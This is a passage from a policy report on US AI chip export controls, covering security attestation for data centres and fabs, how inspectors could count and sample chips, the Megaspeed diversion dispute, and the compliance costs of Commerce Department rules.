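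Morrison Foerster list one provision bearing on security records that survived the formal rescission of November 2026, the licence exception for manufacturing abroad. The exception sets no standard for locks, guards or networks, but as written in 2025 it required exporters to be able to account for the number of controlled items entering and leaving each facility, with records updated at least every six months.

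The data-centre programme came from the separate October 2024 rule. BIS describes the rescission as undoing the Diffusion Rule's changes, which implies that Supplement No. 10 is gone and the original programme is back. But its summary doesn't mention the programme, so an operator should check the current regulations before applying.

If the programme is available, it has become more useful to the Johor company, because exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to a Malaysian buyer. Validated status would remove the need for a licence for each shipment, but the remote access rule would still apply. Chips received under the programme can't be used for any activity restricted by part 744 of the export regulations, which is where BIS put the remote access rule.

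### FedRAMP and CMMC

An American attestation scheme for AI sites would probably borrow from FedRAMP, which checks cloud services that federal agencies use, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks defence contractors.

FedRAMP's High baseline has 410 controls, compared with 323 at Moderate and 156 at Low. A cloud provider first writes a security plan that defines the service's boundary. An accredited assessor tests the controls inside that boundary, and the provider lists the weaknesses it hasn't fixed, with deadlines for fixing them. A federal agency that wants the service then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After approval, the provider scans its systems every month and undergoes a new assessment every year.

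FedRAMP approval has often taken a year or more. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, cut the wait for its own final review to about five weeks and began testing FedRAMP 20x, a faster scheme built on automated checks. There is no official price, but agencies and cloud providers gave the Government Accountability Office estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions for a 2024 review.

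The Johor company couldn't obtain FedRAMP approval, because it has no federal agency as a customer. The Diffusion Rule therefore used FedRAMP's controls and assessors without requiring its approval. An accredited assessor would have attested each year that the site met the FedRAMP High requirements, and BIS could have asked to see the result. A future scheme could sensibly copy this arrangement.

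CMMC uses self-attestation, outside audits and government assessment at different levels. The Defense Department published cost estimates with its 2024 rule:

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The company, yearly | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| 2, self-assessed | 110 | The company, every three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| 2, certified | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
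| 3 | 134 | The Defense Department, every three years | $2.7 million to set up, then $490,000 a year | $21.1 million to set up, then $4.1 million a year |

The Level 2 figures cover three years of assessment and yearly statements by a senior official. They leave out the cost of the safeguards, which contractors were already supposed to have. The Level 3 figures cover the engineering work to meet that level's 24 extra requirements, and the assessment is an additional cost.

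CMMC approval has no fixed timeline. Preparation commonly takes many months, and the wait after that depends on finding an assessor. A company that scores at least 88 out of 110 at Level 2 and has none of certain critical gaps can get a conditional certificate and 180 days to fix the rest. The department is phasing the scheme in, and private certification was due to start appearing widely in contracts on 10 November 2026.

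On these estimates, replacing self-assessment with an outside audit adds less than $70,000 over three years, or about the price of two H100s. An AI data centre would cost more to audit than a typical contractor's office network, but the main expense would still be meeting the standard. The audit fee is therefore a poor reason to accept self-attestation from a site with 10,000 chips.

### Standards for chip factories

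Neither programme was designed for a fab, where the most exposed computers are often inside the manufacturing tools. In 2018 a computer virus spread through several TSMC plants after staff installed a new tool without checking it for malware. The shutdown cost the company about $85 million.

TSMC and others then worked on standards for equipment suppliers through SEMI, the industry's trade association. SEMI E187, published in 2022, covers new tools that run Windows or Linux. It requires suppliers to deliver them with a supported operating system, secure network settings, protection against malware and the ability to log security events. SEMI E188 calls for malware scans, and a record of the results, when a supplier delivers or services a tool.

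Both standards suit the problem they were written for, and a large buyer such as TSMC can write them into its purchase contracts. But fabs run tools for decades, and E187 doesn't cover older tools already installed. Neither standard deals with who may enter the building, how the fab stops people from smuggling out finished dies, or how it protects its customers' designs, so a plant that buys only compliant tools could still have Nvidia's design files stolen from an office server.

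An attestation for a fab would therefore need to pair the SEMI standards with rules for office networks, staff and stock. NIST published a draft security profile for chip manufacturing in February 2025 that covers more of these areas, but it is voluntary guidance and wasn't written as a pass-or-fail test.

### How a sound attestation fails

An operator can make an attestation true by narrowing what it covers. The Johor company could certify its chip halls but leave out the separate network that engineers use to manage the servers. The attestation would be accurate, but an intruder who got into that network could still control every machine in the halls.

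Sampling can also miss badly configured servers. The site's 10,000 H100s sit in about 1,250 servers. If 25 of them are badly configured and the assessor checks 25 at random, there is a 60% chance of missing every bad one. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the assessor would need to check about 140. Automated scans can cover every server every month, so they provide better evidence than a yearly visit, though they find only the faults they are programmed to look for.

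Evidence also becomes outdated. A test in January doesn't cover 2,000 chips that arrive in June or a contractor who starts in August. MORSECORP's false score stayed on file for more than two years. Yearly audits shorten the time that changes go unchecked, and the continuing duty in the validated end user programme eliminates it in principle, but only if the company notices the changes and reports them.

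A site can pass every check and still be breached. In 2023, hackers linked to China read email held in Microsoft's cloud, including the account of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. Microsoft's email service had FedRAMP approval. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the intrusion preventable. It found that the hackers had used a signing key created in 2016 for Microsoft's consumer accounts. The company should have retired the key years earlier, and it should never have worked on government mail.

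Attestations are still useful, because most intruders exploit ordinary carelessness, and a company that has to scan its machines every month will be less careless. But regulators should treat an attestation as a minimum and keep the power to inspect what lies outside the boundary the company drew.

### How much security AI data centres need

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, provides the usual scale for measuring security. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a site could probably stop. A site at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can stop criminal gangs and many insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 their top-priority operations. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

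Developers have been fairly open about the limits of their security. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it added more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data much like those in the Diffusion Rule. It designed them to stop non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically, which leaves them well short of SL5 on RAND's scale.

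*America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, drew on interviews with security specialists and data-centre staff. It reported that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months or more, and warned that sites depend on Chinese-made parts that are hard to replace. Its examples are partly redacted, so outsiders can't check them, and professional security testers tend to find everything insecure. But large data centres do rely on a few big transformers and cooling units, many of them outdoors, and replacements can take more than a year to arrive.

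The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the SL5 Task Force has since started drafting recommendations for sites at the top security level. BIS's summary of the November 2026 measures, the newest binding rule, lists customer checks, licences and reporting but no cybersecurity standard for the data centres that receive the chips.

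FedRAMP High would make a poorly run site more secure, and a regulator could demand it soon because the controls and assessors already exist. It was written to protect sensitive government data, not a file that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal. An SL5 attestation would be meaningless today because no site could honestly sign one. The government would have to help design the defences for the few data centres that hold the most valuable models, then test those defences with its own attackers, because a private assessor can't imitate a state intelligence service.

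## How an inspection would run

The closest thing to an AI data-centre inspection today is an end-use check, in which a US official visits a foreign buyer to see whether American goods are where they should be. BIS makes fewer than 2,000 of these checks a year, on goods of every kind. Proposals for AI chips would require much more of inspectors, who would have to account for thousands of identical devices at a single site and, in some cases, work out what the devices had been used for.

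### End-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 54 of them before the goods shipped and the rest afterwards. Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 of these officers in June 2025, which works out at about 135 checks each, or more than two a week.

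Kessler (2026), who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026 and asked for enough money to post 65. Kessler also said the bureau's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

To begin a check, a specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments. BIS then tells the host government or the company about the visit. The officer travels to the goods' final destination, checks whether they are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised, and collects evidence. BIS rates the result favourable, unfavourable or "unverified", which means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could find the business. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022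 and 2023, 94 were rated unverified, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026).

The auditors also found that most of the specialists they interviewed didn't know about or use BIS's main guidelines for choosing shipments. One specialist looked at shipments that were 12 months old, and another went back five years. The specialists relied heavily on manual searches and spreadsheets to go through millions of records.

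The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered China and Hong Kong. In fiscal 2024, BIS chose 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000. The share was probably higher for sensitive items, since most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods. The poor follow-up is harder to excuse. BIS's managers learned from the auditors that, of 642 checks BIS chose over five years, 99 were still open in its system and officers had never carried out 23 of them.

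BIS can't force a foreign company to admit inspectors, but it can cut off the company's supplies. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can move a company from its Unverified List to the much stricter Entity List if BIS can't complete a check within 60 days, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Kurland (2024), a BIS official, told a Senate committee that BIS put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List in 2023 for failing to schedule checks in time. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. The threat seems to have worked, though the end of China's pandemic travel restrictions must have helped.

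### The draft rule of March 2026

In early 2026 the Trump administration considered tying large chip purchases to visits by US officials. The Commerce Department had drafted a rule that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, as Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) and the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described terms that became stricter as the number of chips rose:

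| Size | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | A fairly quick review |
| Larger clusters | Clearance before applying for a licence; conditions could include site visits and detailed disclosure of the buyer's business |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials |

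Some buyers could also have qualified for an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to use software that stopped the chips from being linked into a cluster. A GB300 has about 3.8 times the total processing performance of an H100, so even the lightest tier went up to the equivalent of about 3,800 H100s.

Few companies buy 200,000 chips, so BIS could probably have visited all the largest sites. Orders for a few thousand chips would have been harder to check, because they are more common and a smuggler could more easily pass one off as legitimate.

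The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, and an official called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In November BIS issued the remote access rule instead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that site visits remain part of the voluntary validated end user programme, whose members must agree to them.

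### Inspecting a data centre

The draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed inspection procedure. Each government would give an international technical body a register of its AI clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so a site couldn't explain missing chips by saying it had thrown them away.

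Declared sites would have continuous monitoring, at first with inspectors present. The agreement provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

The procedure has a serious flaw because a challenge inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own satellites and spies, but neither could count on getting inside the other's suspected sites.

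Suppose Malaysia has joined the agreement and inspectors come to a data centre in Johor that has declared 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. They would start by asking for documents, such as delivery and repair records, floor plans, and several months of power and network logs. They should copy the logs before touring the site, so that nobody can edit them to match the count.

Inspectors would catch crude fraud by walking the aisles and counting servers. Software can list the serial number of every working chip in minutes, but the operator controls the software, so the inspectors would also open a sample of servers and read the numbers themselves. They would choose serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, to find out whether any have gone missing. They would also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the register, to check for chips the site never declared.

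Power records would reveal missing chips only if many were gone. Removing a thousand H100s would cut the servers' maximum draw of 13 megawatts by about 1.3 megawatts, and a week of light use could reduce the load by more than that. Network records are more useful, because switches can log which servers are connected to them. If 125 servers disconnected on the same night in March and never reconnected, inspectors would know which night to ask about.

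Under an agreement that limits training, inspectors would also have to check what the chips had been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a record of every job and the inspectors verify as many as they can. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 operations, the draft agreement's limit, would take about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% of the chips' full 16-bit speed. To rule out such a run, the inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the month's chip-hours. They would also need a running total, because an operator could spread a forbidden run over several months.

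Inspectors can learn things from interviews that logs don't record. They might ask technicians, without their managers present, which rooms they can't enter and how many servers they repaired last month. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistle-blower programmes to work well, and the draft agreement would offer asylum to people who report violations.

The inspectors would then list any discrepancies and give the operator a chance to explain them. A missing chip might be at a repair centre, for example. If the explanation didn't satisfy them, the dispute would pass to governments. Under the draft agreement, a country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The agreement's council could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

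The company in Johor cannot itself appeal under this dispute process. A fair scheme would need to let it appeal to people who took no part in the inspection, because the company could lose its chips over a mistaken finding.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If *m* of a site's *N* chips are missing and the inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they find nothing wrong is roughly:

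(1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, this figure has to fall to 5%. At a site with 10,000 chips, that gives:

| Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | About 60 |
| 100 (1%) | About 300 |
| 17 (0.17%) | About 1,600 |
| 10 (0.1%) | About 2,600 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 |

A sample of 300 is manageable. If opening a server and reading a number takes 15 minutes, five teams could finish in about 15 hours. But the draft agreement forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, and inspectors would have to check about 1,600 chips to detect the loss of just enough to build such a cluster.

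The size of the site makes little difference to how many chips inspectors need to check, as long as the missing share stays the same. If 1% of 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would still need to check only about 300.

Small thefts are also easier to detect when they are repeated at many sites. Suppose a government took ten chips from each of 100 data centres of this size. Sampling 300 chips at any one of them would have only a 26% chance of exposing the theft, but inspectors who did this at all 100 would expect to find chips missing at about 26.

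Checking one chip in each of 300 servers is safer than checking all eight chips in each of 37 servers (296 chips), though opening fewer servers would save time. The 37-server check would have a 95% chance of finding a gap if someone had taken one chip from each of 100 servers, but only about a 30% chance if they had taken all the chips from 12 servers.

All these figures hold only if inspectors can recognise a missing chip. Someone could move a label to another chip, so inspectors should also have some chips sign a message with their secret keys, which is much harder to fake.

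### Inspecting a chip factory

Scher and colleagues give much less detail about chip factories, and their agreement leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. They note that TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its five-nanometre process, probably at only two or three plants, so inspectors could start with very few sites.

An inspector could choose a batch of wafers from the factory's production log and trace it back to the start. The log should show which machines processed the batch and which masks (the plates that carry a chip's pattern) they used. A factory needs a set of masks for each design, so its stored masks show what it is equipped to make. The inspector could compare them with the designs customers had permission to order or, under current US rules, with the list of approved designers.

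The inspector would then follow the batch forward through its test results and shipping records. If the factory shipped 1,000 good dies and the packaging company recorded receiving 940, someone would have to explain the other 60. The inspector would notice the discrepancy only by seeing both companies' records.

Wafers that the factory never logged are harder to find, but inspectors can compare the factory's log with the machines' own records. Suppose a design needs 14 passes per wafer through ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and the factory has logged 1,000 wafers. The machines should have recorded about 14,000 passes. If they recorded 15,400, the factory may have processed another 100 wafers, enough for about 4,200 working H100 dies at a 70% yield. Test wafers and repeated steps could explain some of the difference, and the factory should be able to show how much.

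Inspectors would also need to tell AI chips from other chips. Scher and colleagues think this is easy now, because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But a factory doesn't attach the memory until packaging, so an inspector looking at a bare wafer would have to rely on the circuits or the design records.

### Which methods are ready

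Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, but that most other verification methods need years of research. Ansari (2026) rated 20 methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reached a similar conclusion.

| Method | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Now | Needs access to the site |
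| Cloud billing records | Now | Cover one provider at a time, and not companies that own their chips |
| Power monitoring | Now, for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Recognising training from activity data | Now, if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against cheating |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably soon, with small changes to existing equipment | Inspectors must monitor the chips and cables |
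| Add-on processors that supervise a chip | Less than two years to design and test one version | Must resist tampering by a government |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | Needs research | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Meters built into chips | 18 months to four years, then four more to spread widely | No working prototype |

Slow links are promising because they limit what chips can do without anyone having to read the operator's code. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group but very slow links to other groups. The group could then answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run.

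For now, inspectors can establish where chips are much more reliably than what the chips have computed. Ansari cites software that used activity data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the software wasn't tested on operators who were trying to disguise their work, as a government breaking a treaty would be.

### Megaspeed

The location of chips can remain in dispute even after they have been counted. US officials, for example, suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Nvidia has said its own visits to Megaspeed's sites found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies breaking export rules.

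The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the November export rule as the first policy response to the scandal. House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

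At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Huang also testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

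Even if Nvidia is right about what its staff saw, the officials could still have good reason for suspicion. Suppose a company has bought 10,000 chips and visitors count 10,000 in its data centres. If the visitors don't read serial numbers, some of those chips could be borrowed. If they visit one site on Monday and another on Thursday, the company could move chips from the first site to the second and have them counted twice. The company could also remove chips the week after the visit.

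A low count wouldn't prove smuggling either. If the inspectors found only 8,000 chips, the rest might be in a warehouse, in transit or awaiting repair. Even a perfect count can't show who is using the chips, because a company in Shanghai could rent them remotely.

To settle a dispute like this, inspectors would need Nvidia's list of serial numbers for the chips it shipped. They would also have to visit every site on the same day and check the customers' login records. Nvidia has the best sales records but also an interest in clearing a large customer, so someone else should count the chips.

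### Trade secrets and managed access

Chip makers and cloud providers have good reason to be wary of inspectors. An engineer inspecting a TSMC plant for a day could learn things a rival would pay a lot for, and a foreign inspector might be working for an intelligence service.

The usual answer is managed access, in which the site covers up whatever the inspectors don't need to see. In the Johor data centre, staff could tape over customers' names and open the servers for an inspector to read the serial numbers. The inspectors could leave their phones outside and use the site's camera, and both sides could check the photographs before anyone took them away. In a chip factory, the inspectors could see batch numbers and wafer counts but not the machines' settings.

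Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, both the country that requested a challenge inspection and the country under inspection would have to approve the inspectors. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Inspectors who review a training run wouldn't be allowed to take data or storage devices out of the building.

A site could hide a violation by claiming that the evidence is confidential, so it should have to offer another way to prove whatever the inspectors need to know. Suppose the Johor operator says that a locked room holds a bank's servers. The inspectors could measure the power going into the room. A hundred busy H100s draw about 70 kilowatts, so a room drawing 5 kilowatts can't be running them. It could still contain chips that are switched off, so the operator might also have to let one inspector look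 in from the doorway.

The draft agreement limits inspectors to passing on relevant information, but it partly undermines this protection by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including registers and inspection results. A South Korean memory maker would have to assume that both governments could read any production records it handed over. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Keeping the detailed records at the factory would reduce that risk considerably.

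### Undeclared sites

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find, and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Satellites can detect the largest sites from their buildings, electrical substations, power lines and waste heat. A government could bury the power lines, but satellites would probably see the digging. A data centre would be easier to hide in a plant that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

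False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed sites. Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power data. Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial sites and five of them hide AI clusters. A method that found all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 105 sites in total. Inspectors making 20 challenge inspections a year would need more than five years to visit them all. The country's own police could visit them much faster, but other governments wouldn't trust the result if they suspected the country of hiding the clusters.

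Inspectors could shorten the list of flagged sites by using sales records to see which are near buyers whose chips are unaccounted for. They could also interview people who install cooling equipment or build data centres.

Inspectors would depend almost entirely on sellers' records and people who had worked at the sites to find small clusters. A thousand H100s would fit in an ordinary warehouse and draw no more power than a small factory might use, so a satellite is unlikely to pick the building out. Sellers' records may be incomplete for the millions of chips already sold.

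## Counting the hours and the money

The Commerce Department estimated that its January 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. For three later measures on AI chips and data centres, it published estimates of paperwork hours but no dollar figure. Some of those estimates are far too low because they cover filling in a form but little of the work behind it. The underestimates hardly matter for the largest companies, whose costs would be below 0.1% of revenue even under generous assumptions, but a small cloud provider could pay more than 1%.

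### How agencies estimate paperwork

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency that wants information from companies generally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House. The agency has to estimate how much work it will cause, in burden hours:

burden hours = respondents × responses per year × hours per response

cost = burden hours × hourly wage

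If 15 companies each file four reports a year and each report takes 80 hours, the total is 4,800 hours a year. At $118 an hour, that costs $566,400. The $118 is the Commerce Department's January 2024 figure for an operations manager, the average wage doubled to cover benefits and overhead. Its figure for a lawyer was $157.

The approval has legal force, because the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a request that lacks a valid control number from the budget office. But BIS often adds new duties to a form that already has a number and says the extra hours fit within the approved total. For its licence application form, that total was 33,133 hours in 2024.

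The Act's definition of burden includes money spent on computer systems, but BIS's published estimates consist mostly of hours. They also leave out the cost of waiting. BIS estimates that a licence application takes 29.4 minutes, which comes to about $58 at $118 an hour. If the decision takes 90 days and a provider keeps 1,000 H100s idle for the customer, the provider loses $4.3 million at $2 per chip per hour.

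Some duties don't involve filling out a form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on chip sales to China requires an outside laboratory to check the capabilities of the chips in every shipment before it leaves the United States. The exporter has to find the laboratory, pay it and wait for the result.

The Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix lost their validated end user status in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year and 495 more burden hours, worth about $58,000. That is an oddly small sum for factories worth billions of dollars.

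### The official estimates

| Measure | Respondents or filings | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud know-your-customer proposal, January 2024 | 25 to 1,837 firms | 245,229 to set up, then 84,494 a year; 127,328 for resellers and reports | $270,672 to $171.7 million a year |
| BIS reporting proposal, September 2024 | 0 to 15 companies | 5,000 a year | None given |
| Validated end user rule, October 2024 | 10 applications | About 5 | None given |
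| Foundry due diligence rule, January 2025 | 375 licence applications a year; 1,704 other submissions | About 184 for the applications, 385 for the rest | None given |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | None in BIS's announcement | None in BIS's announcement | None in BIS's announcement |

The January 2024 proposal has by far the most detailed estimate. Its text in the Federal Register (2024) prices each task for a single provider:

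| Task | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rule (once) | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Write a customer identification programme (once) | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Teach foreign resellers the rules (once) | $15,730 | $15,730 |
| Check new customers, each year | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Update the programme, each year | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certify compliance, each year | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Handle reports from resellers and on AI training, each year | $4,084 | $11,000 |

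A provider with foreign resellers would therefore spend about $27,000 once and between $14,600 and $93,200 a year after that.

The high total for the industry is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because the department didn't know how many firms it would regulate. It based the low count on a core group of cloud companies and the high count on industries that resell cloud services. The high count is close to the country's total of roughly 1,800 telecommunications resellers, and the department admitted it had no data on how many of them sell cloud computing.

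The estimate is probably too low for the biggest providers. The department assumed that each firm would open 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year and that each check would take 20 minutes. It also said that four large providers dominate the market. One of them might well open a million foreign accounts in a year. A million checks would cost about $39 million, more than half the high estimate for customer checks at all 1,837 firms. Software could do most of those checks for much less than $39 each, but it would be worse at tracing a shell company's owners.

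The department put the government's own cost at $409,200, based on two officials each spending ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour, but those numbers multiply to $1,023,000. The burden hours appear to assume one update of the identification programme a year, while the high cost estimate assumes three.

For the September 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a single figure of 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two working weeks a quarter for one person, and would cost each company about $39,000 a year. The figure is believable for writing the answers, but looks low if it must also cover lawyers' review of every sentence about a company's cybersecurity and its tests for dangerous capabilities.

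The foundry rule's figures are much harder to believe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) expected 1,704 new submissions to take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. The submissions include quarterly reports on authorised designers and applications to join the approved lists. Each report comes with a vetting form of 21 questions, so an average of 14 minutes seems too low.

*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, the October 2024 rule, allows the standard 29.4 minutes for an application that includes a cybersecurity plan, a personnel security plan and an account of how much computing each use needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates more realistically in a separate notice, which allows 15 hours for a request to be removed from the Entity List or the Unverified List.

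BIS had little legal reason to produce better estimates. It did not class either the validated end user rule or the foundry rule as a "significant regulatory action", the category that requires a full analysis of costs and benefits. Export control law also let it issue both rules without first asking for public comment, which excused it from studying their effect on small businesses.

BIS gave no cost estimate when it announced the remote access rule. The bureau usually estimates about half an hour per licence application, so even 1,000 applications under the rule would add only about 490 hours. Most of the work would be tracing who owns each customer and, for some operators, separating their machines.

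### What a fab and a cloud provider might pay

No current rule imposes registration, regular reports, customer checks, a security assessment and an annual inspection on the same company. The table estimates what all five would cost a large fab company, a hyperscale cloud provider and a small cloud provider.

The fab company and the hyperscale provider each have revenue of $100 billion a year, roughly what TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each earned in 2024. The small provider has 600 H100s at one site, which bring in about $10 million a year if customers rent them nearly all the time at $2 an hour each.

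The January 2024 proposal gives the $118 wage, the 20-minute check on an ordinary customer, and the small provider's 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. The other inputs are assumptions. The lowest security figures are about the price of a private CMMC assessment, and the highest, for the large companies, are close to the yearly cost of CMMC's strictest level.

| | Fab company | Hyperscale provider | Small cloud provider |
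|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (assumed) | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Sites (assumed) | 4 | 50 | 1 |
| Registration, hours (assumed) | 100–1,000 | 500–5,000 | 10–100 |
| Quarterly reports, hours (assumed) | 200–2,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 20–200 |
| Customer checks, hours (partly assumed) | 200–5,000 | 2,000–333,000 | 33–333 |
| One inspection, hours (assumed) | 200–2,000 | 200–2,000 | 40–400 |
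| Staff cost at $118 an hour | $83,000–$1.2 million | $437,000–$41.3 million | $12,000–$122,000 |
| Security assessment (assumed) | $100,000–$4 million | $100,000–$4 million | $100,000–$500,000 |
| Systems and outside lawyers (assumed) | $100,000–$5 million | $1 million–$20 million | $20,000–$200,000 |
| **Total** | **$283,000–$10.2 million** | **$1.5 million–$65.3 million** | **$132,000–$822,000** |
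| **Share of revenue** | **0.0003%–0.01%** | **0.0015%–0.07%** | **1.3%–8.2%** |

The fab company spends ten hours checking each of 20 unfamiliar chip designers in the low case, and 25 hours on each of 200 in the high case. Even the high total is less than one hour's revenue, about $11.4 million. An inspection that stopped all four plants for an hour could cost more than everything else in the table combined, so a fab has more reason to negotiate where inspectors can go than how many forms it files.

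The hyperscale provider's total depends almost entirely on which customers it has to check. The low case covers 500 customers who rent large numbers of AI chips, at four hours each. The high case covers a million ordinary foreign accounts at 20 minutes each, and these checks take up 95% of the staff hours. If the provider instead spent 40 hours on each of the 500 large customers and kept every other high-case assumption, its total would fall from $65.3 million to $28.4 million, and it would learn far more about the customers who could train a powerful model.

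### Why small providers pay more

The small provider's staff costs are only one or two percent of revenue, even in the high case. Its security assessment and systems cost much more because these costs don't shrink in proportion to the number of chips. An assessor has to read a full security plan whether the site has 600 chips or 60,000. A cost of 8% of revenue could wipe out a small company's profit, while 0.07% would have little effect on the hyperscale provider's finances.

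The Commerce Department considered exempting small firms from the January 2024 proposal but rejected the idea because hackers could use a small provider to attack everyone else. That reasoning makes sense for hacking but much less for AI training, because 600 H100s would have to run at full speed for more than two years to reach the reporting threshold.

Thresholds based on computing power do fairly well at sparing small companies these costs. BIS certified that its September 2024 proposal would have no significant effect on small businesses, since companies with revenue below $47 million (its upper limit for a small business) don't normally own clusters big enough to be covered. A small provider with a single site of 600 H100s, not linked to any other, also can't cross the remote access rule's threshold, whoever its customers are. It could still need a licence to receive its chips in Malaysia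 or one of the other four countries with tighter rules.

### The dispute over cost

Companies and trade groups objected most strongly to the January 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the department it had "grave concerns" about harm to a wide range of businesses and to users' privacy, and that the proposal had "fatal flaws". *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that the proposed methods wouldn't work, in which case even the low cost estimate would be too high.

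Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at CSET, more usefully considered the duties separately. They supported customer identification despite its limits, but wanted BIS to delay the requirement to report AI training until allies had adopted matching rules.

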